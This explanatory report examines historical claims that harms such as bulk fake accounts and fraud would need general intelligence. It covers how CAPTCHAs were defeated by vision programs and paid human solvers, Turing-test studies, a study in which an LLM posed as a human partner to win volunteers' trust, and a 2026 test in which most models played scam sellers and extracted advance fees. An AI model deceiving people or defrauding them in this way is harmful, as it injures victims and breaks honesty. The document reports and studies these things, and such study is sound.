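# Claims That AI Harms Would Require General Intelligence, and How They Have Aged

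## What it means to say a harm requires general intelligence

For decades, people in and around the field of artificial intelligence (AI) have made statements about what a machine would need before it could do a given task. Some of those tasks are harmful, such as opening fake accounts in bulk, swindling people, changing minds on a mass scale, breaking into computer networks, or helping someone misuse biology. Some people have said that such harms would require general intelligence, which is roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. In this report, a "requirement claim" is a dated statement that nobody can automate a given harm without general or human-like intelligence, or some ability that the speaker treats as equivalent.

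Saying that a harm requires general intelligence also implies when defenders need to start worrying about it. If the claim is true, they can wait until general intelligence is near, but if it is false, a program that nobody would consider intelligent could cause the harm decades earlier.

### General and narrow systems

General intelligence means the ability to do most cognitive tasks a person can do, including new ones. In a machine it is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used that phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Older statements tend to use "strong AI" or "human-level intelligence" to mean roughly the same thing.

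*Pathways to AGI* (2026) states that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition. It attributes this partly to AI companies, which supply many of the definitions and tend to base them on the features of their own best model. One definition common in expert surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is a system that could do most people's jobs as well as an ordinary worker. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI systems on adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are old now, but they show how uneven an AI system's abilities can be. They were strong on knowledge and very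 weak at storing long-term memories. A system this uneven can score far below 100% and still have all the abilities that a particular crime requires.

Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* gives the reason as Claude, the company's model, writing code about as well as its top engineers. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided instead of setting a single threshold, and requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. On this view, a claim that a harm requires general intelligence can't be checked later against a system with some skill and some generality unless the speaker said how much of each the task needs.

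A narrow system, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as reading distorted text. The best-known narrow systems of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules of thumb to a small, fixed subject. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a study of what AI could do for diplomats, described them as collections of 300 to 15,000 rules that worked well inside their subject but failed suddenly outside it, with no means of recovery. Researchers called this brittleness. Doctors checked every diagnosis such a program made. Mallery also observed that fairly simple programs could reproduce an expert's specialised judgement, while the common sense of ordinary people remained "practically inscrutable". These failures gave people good reason to suspect that an open-ended task, full of surprises, would need a different kind of machine.

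Large language models (LLMs) blur the old division between narrow and general AI. An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Developers train it to predict text and then adapt it to answer questions, write and use tools. A single LLM can translate, converse and program, so it is plainly broader than an expert system, though people disagree about whether it is general. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take many steps towards a goal.

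### AI-complete

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for tasks that seemed to need the whole of intelligence at once. The entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence and which are, "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are seeing as well as a human does, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human does. According to the 1991 version of the entry, every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" these problems seemed to need, and the 2003 version repeated that sentence with only the year updated.

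The word is a loose analogy with NP-completeness, which has an exact meaning in the mathematical theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives two conditions for calling a problem NP-complete. The problem must belong to NP, and anyone with a black box that solved it must be able to use the box to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for all of them. Researchers have proved that thousands of problems, from physics to industrial scheduling, are NP-complete.

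The term "AI-complete" was modeled on "NP-complete", but without comparable proofs to support it. Nobody had shown, for example, that a program able to see could also hold a conversation after some quick conversion of inputs and outputs. *AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, mentions attempts to formalize the notion but adds that people mostly use the word to convey how hard a problem seems.

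One such attempt is Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. It starts from an imaginary "human oracle", a function that can compute anything that any human mind can. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it in polynomial time. Yampolskiy offers a proof that the Turing test, a conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a person, is AI-complete. He argues that any problem a person can solve can be put to the machine as a question, with the solution required as the answer. The paper then extends the result to answering questions and understanding speech.

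This proof depends on the judge being free to ask any question. Yampolskiy concedes that a machine that only had to answer stand-alone questions would be far less capable, and IBM's Watson had already done remarkably well against human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Chess does not qualify as AI-complete either, because a chess position can encode only a limited amount of information. By the same reasoning, most harmful tasks would not qualify in the form a criminal needs, since a single deceptive email does not have to encode every question a judge could ask. An earlier definition, which Luis von Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2003 to support CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, used no such reductions and relied on agreement among AI researchers that a problem was hard. Calling a task AI-complete therefore meant reporting an expert's judgment of its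 difficulty, which is some evidence but much weaker than the mathematical name suggests.

### Chess, 1979 to 1997

Chess is a harmless example of a requirement claim with a clear outcome. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, music and mathematical logic, ends one chapter with ten questions about the future of AI and speculative answers. One question is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Hofstadter answers "No", but adds that there might be programs that can beat anyone at chess and also do other things. They would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game out of boredom and suggest talking about poetry.

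The argument for this speculation is that beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence. That intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", that is, to stop following the rules of an activity and look at it from outside. Nobody can confine a program with that ability to chess, so the unbeatable chess program will be general.

In February 1996 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match. Hofstadter changed his mind at once. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the match carried by The Spokesman-Review, quotes him as saying "I used to think chess required thought". It now appeared to him that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games.

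Deep Blue was about as narrow as a system can be. It examined some 200 million move sequences a second and used an evaluation procedure to discard the hopeless ones. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or tell whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. After the second match, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) added that it could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up.

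So the first step of Hofstadter's argument was false, and his conclusion no longer followed. The later steps could still be right. Davis called the prediction "thoroughly disproved" but still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" about minds, because the ability to stand back from the game had let Kasparov find the machine's weaknesses in 1996. This is a fair defence of Hofstadter's theory of intelligence, but it doesn't support his forecast about what a machine needs to win at chess.

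François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not show general intelligence. People use general abilities to play chess, and someone who has those abilities can learn many other things too. But an engineer can study one task, work out a solution and write it as a program, which then has the skill without the abilities used to find the solution. For Chollet, the only intelligence at work in such a case is the engineer's. The same objection applies to any claim that AI would need a certain ability to do a task, such as committing fraud, because people need that ability to do it.

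Such claims are not always foolish. Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times in 1996 that this made it mathematically trivial and quite unlike football or war. He said this after the machine had begun to win, when a near-consensus was forming that chess had never needed intelligence, but the contrast is real. Most harmful tasks look more like war than chess, because the information is incomplete and other people resist. Each task has to be examined separately to see whether it also has shortcuts.

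### Three strengths of claim

Claims about what machines cannot yet do vary considerably in strength, and discussions of chess include an example at each level.

The strongest claim is that a task requires general or human-level intelligence, as Hofstadter said in 1979. A narrow system that does the task refutes this claim. A broadly capable system that does it does not, at least for anyone willing to call that system general, so the disputed definition of general intelligence starts to matter. If an LLM that scores 57% on one scale of general intelligence commits a fraud, readers will disagree about whether this refutes or confirms the claim that fraud requires general intelligence.

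A weaker sort of claim replaces general intelligence with another requirement, such as creativity, understanding, common sense, or a new paradigm in AI research. Hofstadter moved to this position in 1996, when he held that chess was less lofty than it had looked but that music and literature required a soul. These requirements are harder to test for than general intelligence, for which people have at least proposed measurements. When a machine does the task, the person who made the claim can respond that creativity was involved after all, or that the task never required it.

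The weakest kind of claim only gives a late date. McDermott told an introductory AI class in 1996 that many years would pass before computers could challenge the best human chess players, and admitted the error after Deep Blue won the following year. Such a forecast is not strictly a requirement claim, because it leaves open what the machine would need, but it belongs in the record because it gave listeners the same reassurance. It is also the simplest to score, because it can be compared with the date the event happened. Forecasts can also be too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and was wrong by three decades.

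Few people made the strongest kind of claim about specific harms, saying explicitly that a machine would need general intelligence to write a fraudulent letter or break into a network. Most of the recorded claims instead name a substitute for general intelligence or predict that the harm would arrive late. A reader who treats them all as failed prophecies about AGI will attribute to people claims they did not make.

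### Five questions for every case

Judging a claim against what came later takes five questions.

1. What exactly did the person say, and when?
2. What did AI systems later do?
3. How general was the system that did it?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. Did the harm occur in the world, or only in a test?

Exact wording matters because people make mistakes when quoting. Even Davis, quoting Hofstadter with a page number, wrote "chess programs" where the book has "chess players". That slip is harmless, but dropping a "fully" or a "probably" would not be. Hofstadter's hedges also matter, because the book presents all ten replies as personal opinions that may change. Later events also have to match the claim they are used to test. Winning one game in 1996 did not show that a program could beat anyone, but winning the match in 1997 came close enough that hardly anybody disputed it.

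Judging whether a system is general is rarely as easy as it was with Deep Blue. Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that simpler systems, existing tools or people can each handle. No component then needs to be general, even if the whole task seems to require general intelligence. At the other extreme, an end-to-end system is a single trained model that does the whole task with no hand-built parts for its steps. Such a model may be narrow or broad, depending on what else it can do.

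It is easy to overlook how much of an AI system's work is done by people. Yampolskiy lists businesses that sold solutions to supposedly AI-complete problems years before any machine could solve them, by quietly having people do the work. Cyphermint, a cheque-cashing service, had workers compare a customer's snapshot with an earlier photograph, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk paid people small sums for tasks that programs of the day couldn't do. An AI system that carries out a crime while a skilled operator chooses the target and repairs the mistakes supports a weaker conclusion about what AI can do than one that works alone. Where people stay in charge, the useful measure is uplift, which is how much better they do at a task with AI than with the resources they already had.

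The last question hardly arises with chess, because the match was the real thing, but with harms it often determines how much a result is worth. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. A test can overstate what a system can do by leaving out the defenders, the delays and the risk of arrest. It can also understate it, if the testers give the system less time or fewer tools than a determined criminal would. An absence of known cases proves little by itself, because people who automate a crime successfully have every reason to keep quiet about how they did it.

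## Mass fake accounts: the 2003 argument for CAPTCHAs

In September 2000 Udi Manber, the chief scientist at Yahoo, told several computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that bots, programs that pose as users, were overrunning the company's services. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) recounts that bots were advertising products in Yahoo's chat rooms and collecting personal information there. Spam companies had also written programs that signed up for hundreds of free email accounts and sent bulk mail from them. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer at the university, proposed giving each new user a small puzzle that people find easy and programs cannot solve. Such a puzzle is called a CAPTCHA, a loose acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Yahoo added one to its registration page.

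*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) sets out the theory behind these puzzles and lists harms including bulk email accounts, spam, dictionary attacks on passwords, and rigged polls. In November 1999, the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. A person can easily cast one vote or open one account, but the harm comes from doing it thousands of times. Keeping programs out therefore looked like enough to prevent it.

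### A hard problem, by agreement

Nobody can prove that programs will always fail a test that people pass because, as von Ahn and colleagues point out, the human brain can itself be seen as a program that passes it. They therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an attacker has no method much better than the best one known for solving a problem such as factoring very large numbers, and then prove that breaking the code would require a much better one.

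The 2003 paper defines an AI problem as a set of questions, a probability distribution for drawing them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly at better than a stated rate. A program solves the problem at level (δ, τ) if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is hard at that level if no current program can do this and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

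A test is a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and any program that passes it often enough could be used as part of another program that solves a hard AI problem. The definition uses a reduction, as proofs of NP-completeness do.

Von Ahn and colleagues gave reductions for two families of problems about distorted pictures. In one family, the task is to name what a distorted picture shows. The test is almost identical to the problem, so the reduction is immediate. Yahoo's puzzle, a single distorted word on a cluttered background, belongs to this family.

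In the other family, the task is to recover the original picture from a distorted copy. The matching test shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose a program passes this test with probability η, and the collection holds N originals. The proof shows how to use that program to find the right original with probability at least

η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 originals, the theorem guarantees that a program that passes 99.9% of the time will find the right one in about a third of cases, but the guarantee drops to under 0.5% of cases for a program that passes 90% of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a program that passes often but not almost always, even though such a program would be very useful to a spammer.

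Repeating the test was supposed to deal with such programs. If the best program passes one puzzle in ten, asking for two in a row cuts its success to one in a hundred. Repetition can widen any gap between people and programs, but the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If people pass 90% of the time and programs improve from 10% to 85%, the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 5. The test then needs about 256 times as many puzzles, which few customers would complete to open an email account.

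Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs create a "win-win situation". Either nobody breaks the CAPTCHA and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and in doing so solves a useful AI problem.

### What they did not claim

Von Ahn and colleagues never mentioned general intelligence in their argument. The harm depended on a program solving one precisely stated problem at a time, and they expected such problems to be solved. They observed that most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised had eventually been solved, and gave chess as an example. They also reported a widespread view among AI researchers that "all hard AI problems are eventually going to be solved". They described reading slightly distorted text as a fairly easy problem of its kind. Once a program could do it, websites would switch to another puzzle, and the accounts they had already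 protected would be unaffected.

This claim is of the middle strength. Unusually for such claims, its requirement was defined, and anyone could check whether a program had met it.

Hofstadter, whose forecast about chess had failed in the 1990s, made a much stronger claim about reading letters. He held that a program able to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do "would have to possess full-scale artificial intelligence". *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), in which the AI company Vicarious announced that its vision system could solve CAPTCHAs, quotes this with approval. Vicarious conceded that its system was still far from human flexibility, but a CAPTCHA tests only a small part of that flexibility, so the two positions are compatible.

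### Programs that passed the tests, 2002 to 2026

Researchers broke Yahoo's puzzle before the theory was published. The puzzle was the easier version of a test called Gimpy, whose harder version showed several overlapping words. Robinson reports that by September 2002, Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori of the University of California, Berkeley, had a program that solved more than 80% of the easy puzzles and about 20% of the hard ones. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this result in their 2003 paper and admitted that no formal proof covered Yahoo's version.

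Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, raised the rates to 92% and 33%. On their web page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, they add that even a 33% success rate would make the harder test useless as a filter, because a bot can try thousands of times. The program grew out of research on recognising objects of all kinds, and the same ideas could find people in photographs. That was broad for computer vision in 2003, but the system was still narrow, with no ability outside vision.

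Websites responded with harder text, and for some years this worked. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), tested a program written to defeat reCAPTCHA, a widely used service that Google now runs. The program solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. Vicarious announced success with text puzzles in 2013 and later reported solving 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve more than 1% of its puzzles.

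By April 2014 Google had a program that could solve reCAPTCHA's distorted text 99% of the time, according to Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014). The company had built it to read house numbers for its maps. The program did better than people had done on earlier versions of reCAPTCHA in the 2010 tests, so requiring several correct answers in a row would have favored the program.

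The next CAPTCHAs used photographs. Malik had told Robinson in 2002 that the hardest puzzles would show very different pictures with one idea in common, such as a photograph of a woman, a Picasso-like painting of one, and a discarded evening gown. A program that matched the human way of solving these would be "a long time coming". The puzzles that websites adopted were much simpler and asked users to pick out buses or fire hydrants. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) traces their history. A program by Sivakorn and two colleagues solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles in 2016, and Plesner and colleagues reported near-perfect rates in 2024. For one of the two main puzzle types, the 2024 system used a model that could recognise only 13 kinds of object.

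Sivakorn and Gottlieb's own test, published in September 2026, used free vision models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The models passed 92.6% of 500 reCAPTCHA sessions, even though they solved only 58% of individual puzzles of one type and 43.5% of the other.

General-purpose models were applied to these puzzles late, and at first they did worse than people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested LLM-based agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle, leaving out distorted text and plain picture-sorting because simple recognition models could already solve them. People averaged 93.3%, and every agent scored well below that. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that in the same year Teoh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types.

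By June 2026 the best general models had nearly caught up on puzzles that check only the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight of them on ten kinds of puzzle. Four models read distorted text without error, and the strongest model averaged 90% across all ten kinds. Eight of the kinds also had a version that checked whether the clicks and drags leading to an answer looked like genuine solving. With that check added, the strongest model's score on those eight fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best score by any model was 45%. The tests used simulated web pages, which lack much of the information a real service has about its visitors, so the results do not show how often these models would get through in practice.

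### People for hire

All these programs attacked the puzzle directly, as the 2003 theory expected. Meanwhile, spammers had found that a bot could fill in the registration form, send the picture to a paid worker elsewhere, and type in the worker's answer.

Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade as customers of eight solving services and through worker accounts at two. The earliest advertisement they found dated from September 2006 and drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. Workers could still earn $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 they commonly earned 75 cents, and some only 50, while customers paid as little as $1. Seven of the eight services returned the right answer 86% to 89% of the time, and the median wait was 14 seconds. The industry could solve about a million puzzles a day.

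These services also adapted quickly. In December 2009, Microsoft deployed a new puzzle that asked users to tell cats from dogs. Within five weeks, one service was selling solutions at double its usual price.

Software could hardly compete with human solvers. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program costing $10,000 to write, with a success rate of 30%, would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than hiring people. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before a program could attempt that many. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, called it "a big waste of time". A forum-spamming program on sale since 2006 had its own puzzle-solving software, but in August 2009 its developer added a connection to human solvers. General-purpose AI also cost more than people at first. Teoh and colleagues' system cost 2.4 cents per puzzle in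 2025, about 24 times what the cheapest human services had charged 15 years earlier.

Unlike most of the computer results, this was real-world abuse. In 82 days the two worker accounts received more than 53,000 puzzles that customers wanted solved, and Microsoft's were the most common on both accounts. A later report by the security company Trend Micro, *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies*, describes services that still sent puzzles to people instead of using advanced machine learning.

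### Where the argument broke

The reductions were sound. They proved that a program able to pass the test could solve the underlying AI problem, but they did not show how much intelligence the problem takes. Reading distorted words turned out to need only a good vision system. Von Ahn and colleagues had not said that a "hard AI problem" meant a problem for human-like machines, and a reader who took it that way would have been wrong from the start.

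*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) holds that LLMs and agents have surpassed what the original designers assumed computers could do and have made their CAPTCHAs obsolete. The designers had assumed only that the programs of their day would fail the tests, and a narrow system, not an LLM, mastered distorted text in 2014.

The win-win conclusion held up better than one might expect. Mori and Malik advanced object recognition, and Blum told Robinson that the result left him "impressed . . . and grateful". Google did the reverse, solving a useful problem for its maps and breaking the CAPTCHA as a by-product. But these advances helped AI research and hurt whoever ran the website. Manber, who could see both sides, said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

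The more serious gap was that the argument allowed for only two outcomes. In the 2003 definitions, the attacker is always a program. Spammers hired people to solve the puzzles, which produced a third outcome in which the puzzle remained too hard for software, AI research gained nothing, and the spammers still got their accounts. Even a puzzle that required general intelligence would not have stopped them, because the people they hired had it.

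### The defenders' reply

Motoyama and colleagues, who documented this, still judged that CAPTCHAs had succeeded at their original purpose, telling people from machines. As of 2010 nobody had a general solver, and writing new solvers was not a viable business. The researchers also thought it short-sighted to judge a CAPTCHA only by whether it keeps attackers out, because it also costs attackers money. Solutions cost $1 per thousand and each spam message earned an estimated thousandth of a cent, so a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new email account to break even, and lost money if the provider closed the account sooner.

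CAPTCHAs therefore gave sites time to introduce more expensive checks. Google had begun to require confirmation by text message, for example when one internet address opened several accounts. On the underground market, Gmail accounts that had typically sold for $8 per thousand became hard to find at any price. Motoyama and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it fits their economic account and suggests that the puzzles remained useful for years after programs and hired workers could solve them.

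That defence depends on the price of a solution, which has kept falling, and on how much trouble the puzzles cause everyone else. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) studied more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA's second version and concluded that it imposed an immense burden and provided no security. Google had begun to rely on other evidence long before. After the 2014 result, its product manager for reCAPTCHA wrote that typing in distorted text "should not be the only factor" in deciding who is human (quoted in IBTimes, *New Google Street View Technology Can Decode CAPTCHA Security Tests*). The service now scores visitors on signs such as their browser and browsing history, and shows a picture puzzle mainly to those who look suspicious. Sivakorn and Gottlieb consider that fallback the weakest part of the defence.

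## Fraud: passing for a person and writing targeted phishing

A CAPTCHA is a Turing test judged by a computer, but most frauds have to fool a person, who reads a stranger's message and decides whether to answer, click on a link or send money. To commit fraud, a program therefore seems to need to pass for a person in conversation and write messages tailored to each recipient, which only people could once do.

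### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In April 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the terms of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The rules treat success as a demonstration of human-level intelligence.

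In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it" because it lacks human experiences. People have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, feel emotions and reflect on themselves. Memory and identity grow out of these experiences, and people talk about them in countless ways.

Kurzweil expected machines to absorb whole libraries of scanned books, and a computer might learn about human experience that way. Kapor answered that people learn mainly by doing and sensing, and that most of what they learn this way is tacit. They never write it down and often could not put it into words, so no library contains it. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance test or winning at *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on remembering facts.

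In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed that most experience is not book learning, but said machines would learn from dealing with people and from watching enormous amounts of human interaction online. He admitted that a machine would have to defend an invented life story, which is harder than defending a true one, even for a person.

Kapor's claim is of the middle strength, since it makes human experience the requirement. It concerns one demanding test, and the essay does not mention fraud. Even if passing that test takes human experience, a swindle that depends on impersonation may not. Each judge in the bet knows that one of the four candidates is a machine, and has two hours with every candidate to find out which. The target of a fraud usually suspects nothing, and a swindler can drop anyone who asks awkward questions.

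### Fake profiles on Ashley Madison

The dating website Ashley Madison had already profited from far cruder impersonation. It served people who wanted affairs, and about five of every six profiles that Americans created there were male. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), filed against the site's owners, the company used fake profiles to attract customers until August 2014. The site had 28,417 of them that year, all but three of them female.

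Staff created these profiles, using photographs and other details from members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles then sent "winks", automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits. These members could receive winks for free but had to buy a full membership to reply. The FTC alleged that until April 2013 many of them bought memberships to reply to fake profiles of women.

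Users could not tell the fake profiles from real ones, according to the FTC, but they also had little chance to try. They had to pay to ask a question, whereas each judge in the bet asks questions for eight hours before giving a verdict. The scheme was a simple case of decomposition. Staff did the difficult part, creating a believable person, by copying real people, and the software only had to send stock messages, which required no human experience and hardly any command of language.

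The complaint contains allegations, not a court's findings. It does not separate the messages that software sent unaided from any that staff sent by hand, and it does not count the users who paid because of a fake profile. Over 1.4 million Americans paid the site for some service between 2002 and 2015, but many of them may never have interacted with a fake profile.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

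By 2025 programs could also pass for a person under questioning, at least for a few minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, first released in 2025) analysed 1,023 games among 284 students and paid online participants. In each game a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human.

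Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Guessing would give 50%. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, in 23%. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 in 59% of its games, LLaMa again in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

The two leading models did this well only when the researchers told them what sort of person to play. With simpler instructions, which still told them to convince the judge they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concluded that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

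A newer model needed less help. In a Finnish-language test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions after reading the game description given to human players. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would catch it, because Finnish makes up much less of the training data than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small enough that the judges' true accuracy could be as high as almost two-thirds, but the result gives no sign that the model had trouble with a less common language.

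Both studies bear on Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to expose a program. They suggest this is because training data are full of people describing experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor may be right that words leave out much of experience, but in a text conversation the judge receives only words from the human candidate too, so the part that nobody can express helps neither side.

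Other evidence favors Kapor more. The Finnish judges who looked for memories, feelings and personal tastes were right slightly more often than wrong, while those who relied on style, such as colloquial language, were wrong much more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor predicted this sort of failure, and it appeared in a test among people who knew the experience well.

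Neither study meets the terms of the bet, so Kapor could still win. The bet's interviews last eight times as long as the longer games in Jones and Bergen's study, and both bettors can sit on the committee that chooses the judges. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions on average.

Fraud sets a lower standard, because a swindler who contacts thousands of people can succeed without fooling most of them. Judges chose even ELIZA over a real person in almost a quarter of the shorter games, though they knew that one of the two was a machine. Some chose it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from AI. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made judges more accurate.

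### A week of trust

A swindler also has to be trusted, which a Turing test does not measure. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance online and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. They simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, who exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program the researchers had built around two general-purpose LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

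On the seventh day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also rated the program higher on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as attentive and a good listener.

The gap in compliance amounts to about six people. Part of it may be due to the different requests, since the program recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced criminals would probably do better. The volunteers had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Above all, the apps were free, so installing one put no money at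 risk. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can win ordinary trust over a week about as well as a briefly trained person, and perhaps better, but it is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings.

After the week, the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because few volunteers had felt doubts during the week, and nearly all of those had dismissed them. But the volunteers must have had some evidence, and a judge who expected a machine from the start might have used it. Kapor's judge, who is warned and determined, could therefore be much harder to fool than a victim, even for the same program.

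### What scam compounds use

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most were low-level workers, mainly trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on making first contact and building trust, mostly by following scripts.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their style and draft replies. The syndicates also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls, so that a victim who asked to see the person would see the face from the profile. People were in charge of the scams throughout, and the software only had to maintain the false identity briefly, for someone who already believed in it.

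No insider described a scam run entirely by AI. Cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. The syndicates also reserved the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled staff. Insiders said that this stage took improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions, and that mistakes were too expensive to risk. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this work even as the earlier stages are automated.

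This resembles Kapor's argument, except that it comes from people with money at stake and applies to only part of the work. Even if they are right about the final stage, few of the workers handle it, so a syndicate could automate most of its labour without a machine that understands a frightened investor.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether models would take the money themselves in a much simpler fraud. Ten models, most of them released in 2026, played a seller who gives away furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, at about 2.5 cents per payment. The conversations typically lasted only three turns, so the figure is weak evidence of what weeks of romantic conversation would cost.

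The buyers in this test were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, and the same model played both sides of each conversation, so Squire describes the test as a measure of willingness rather than capability. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 obtained payment in 99 of its 120 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in its role but let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. When the seller went along with the scheme, buyers whose instructions made them wary of strangers paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other buyers.

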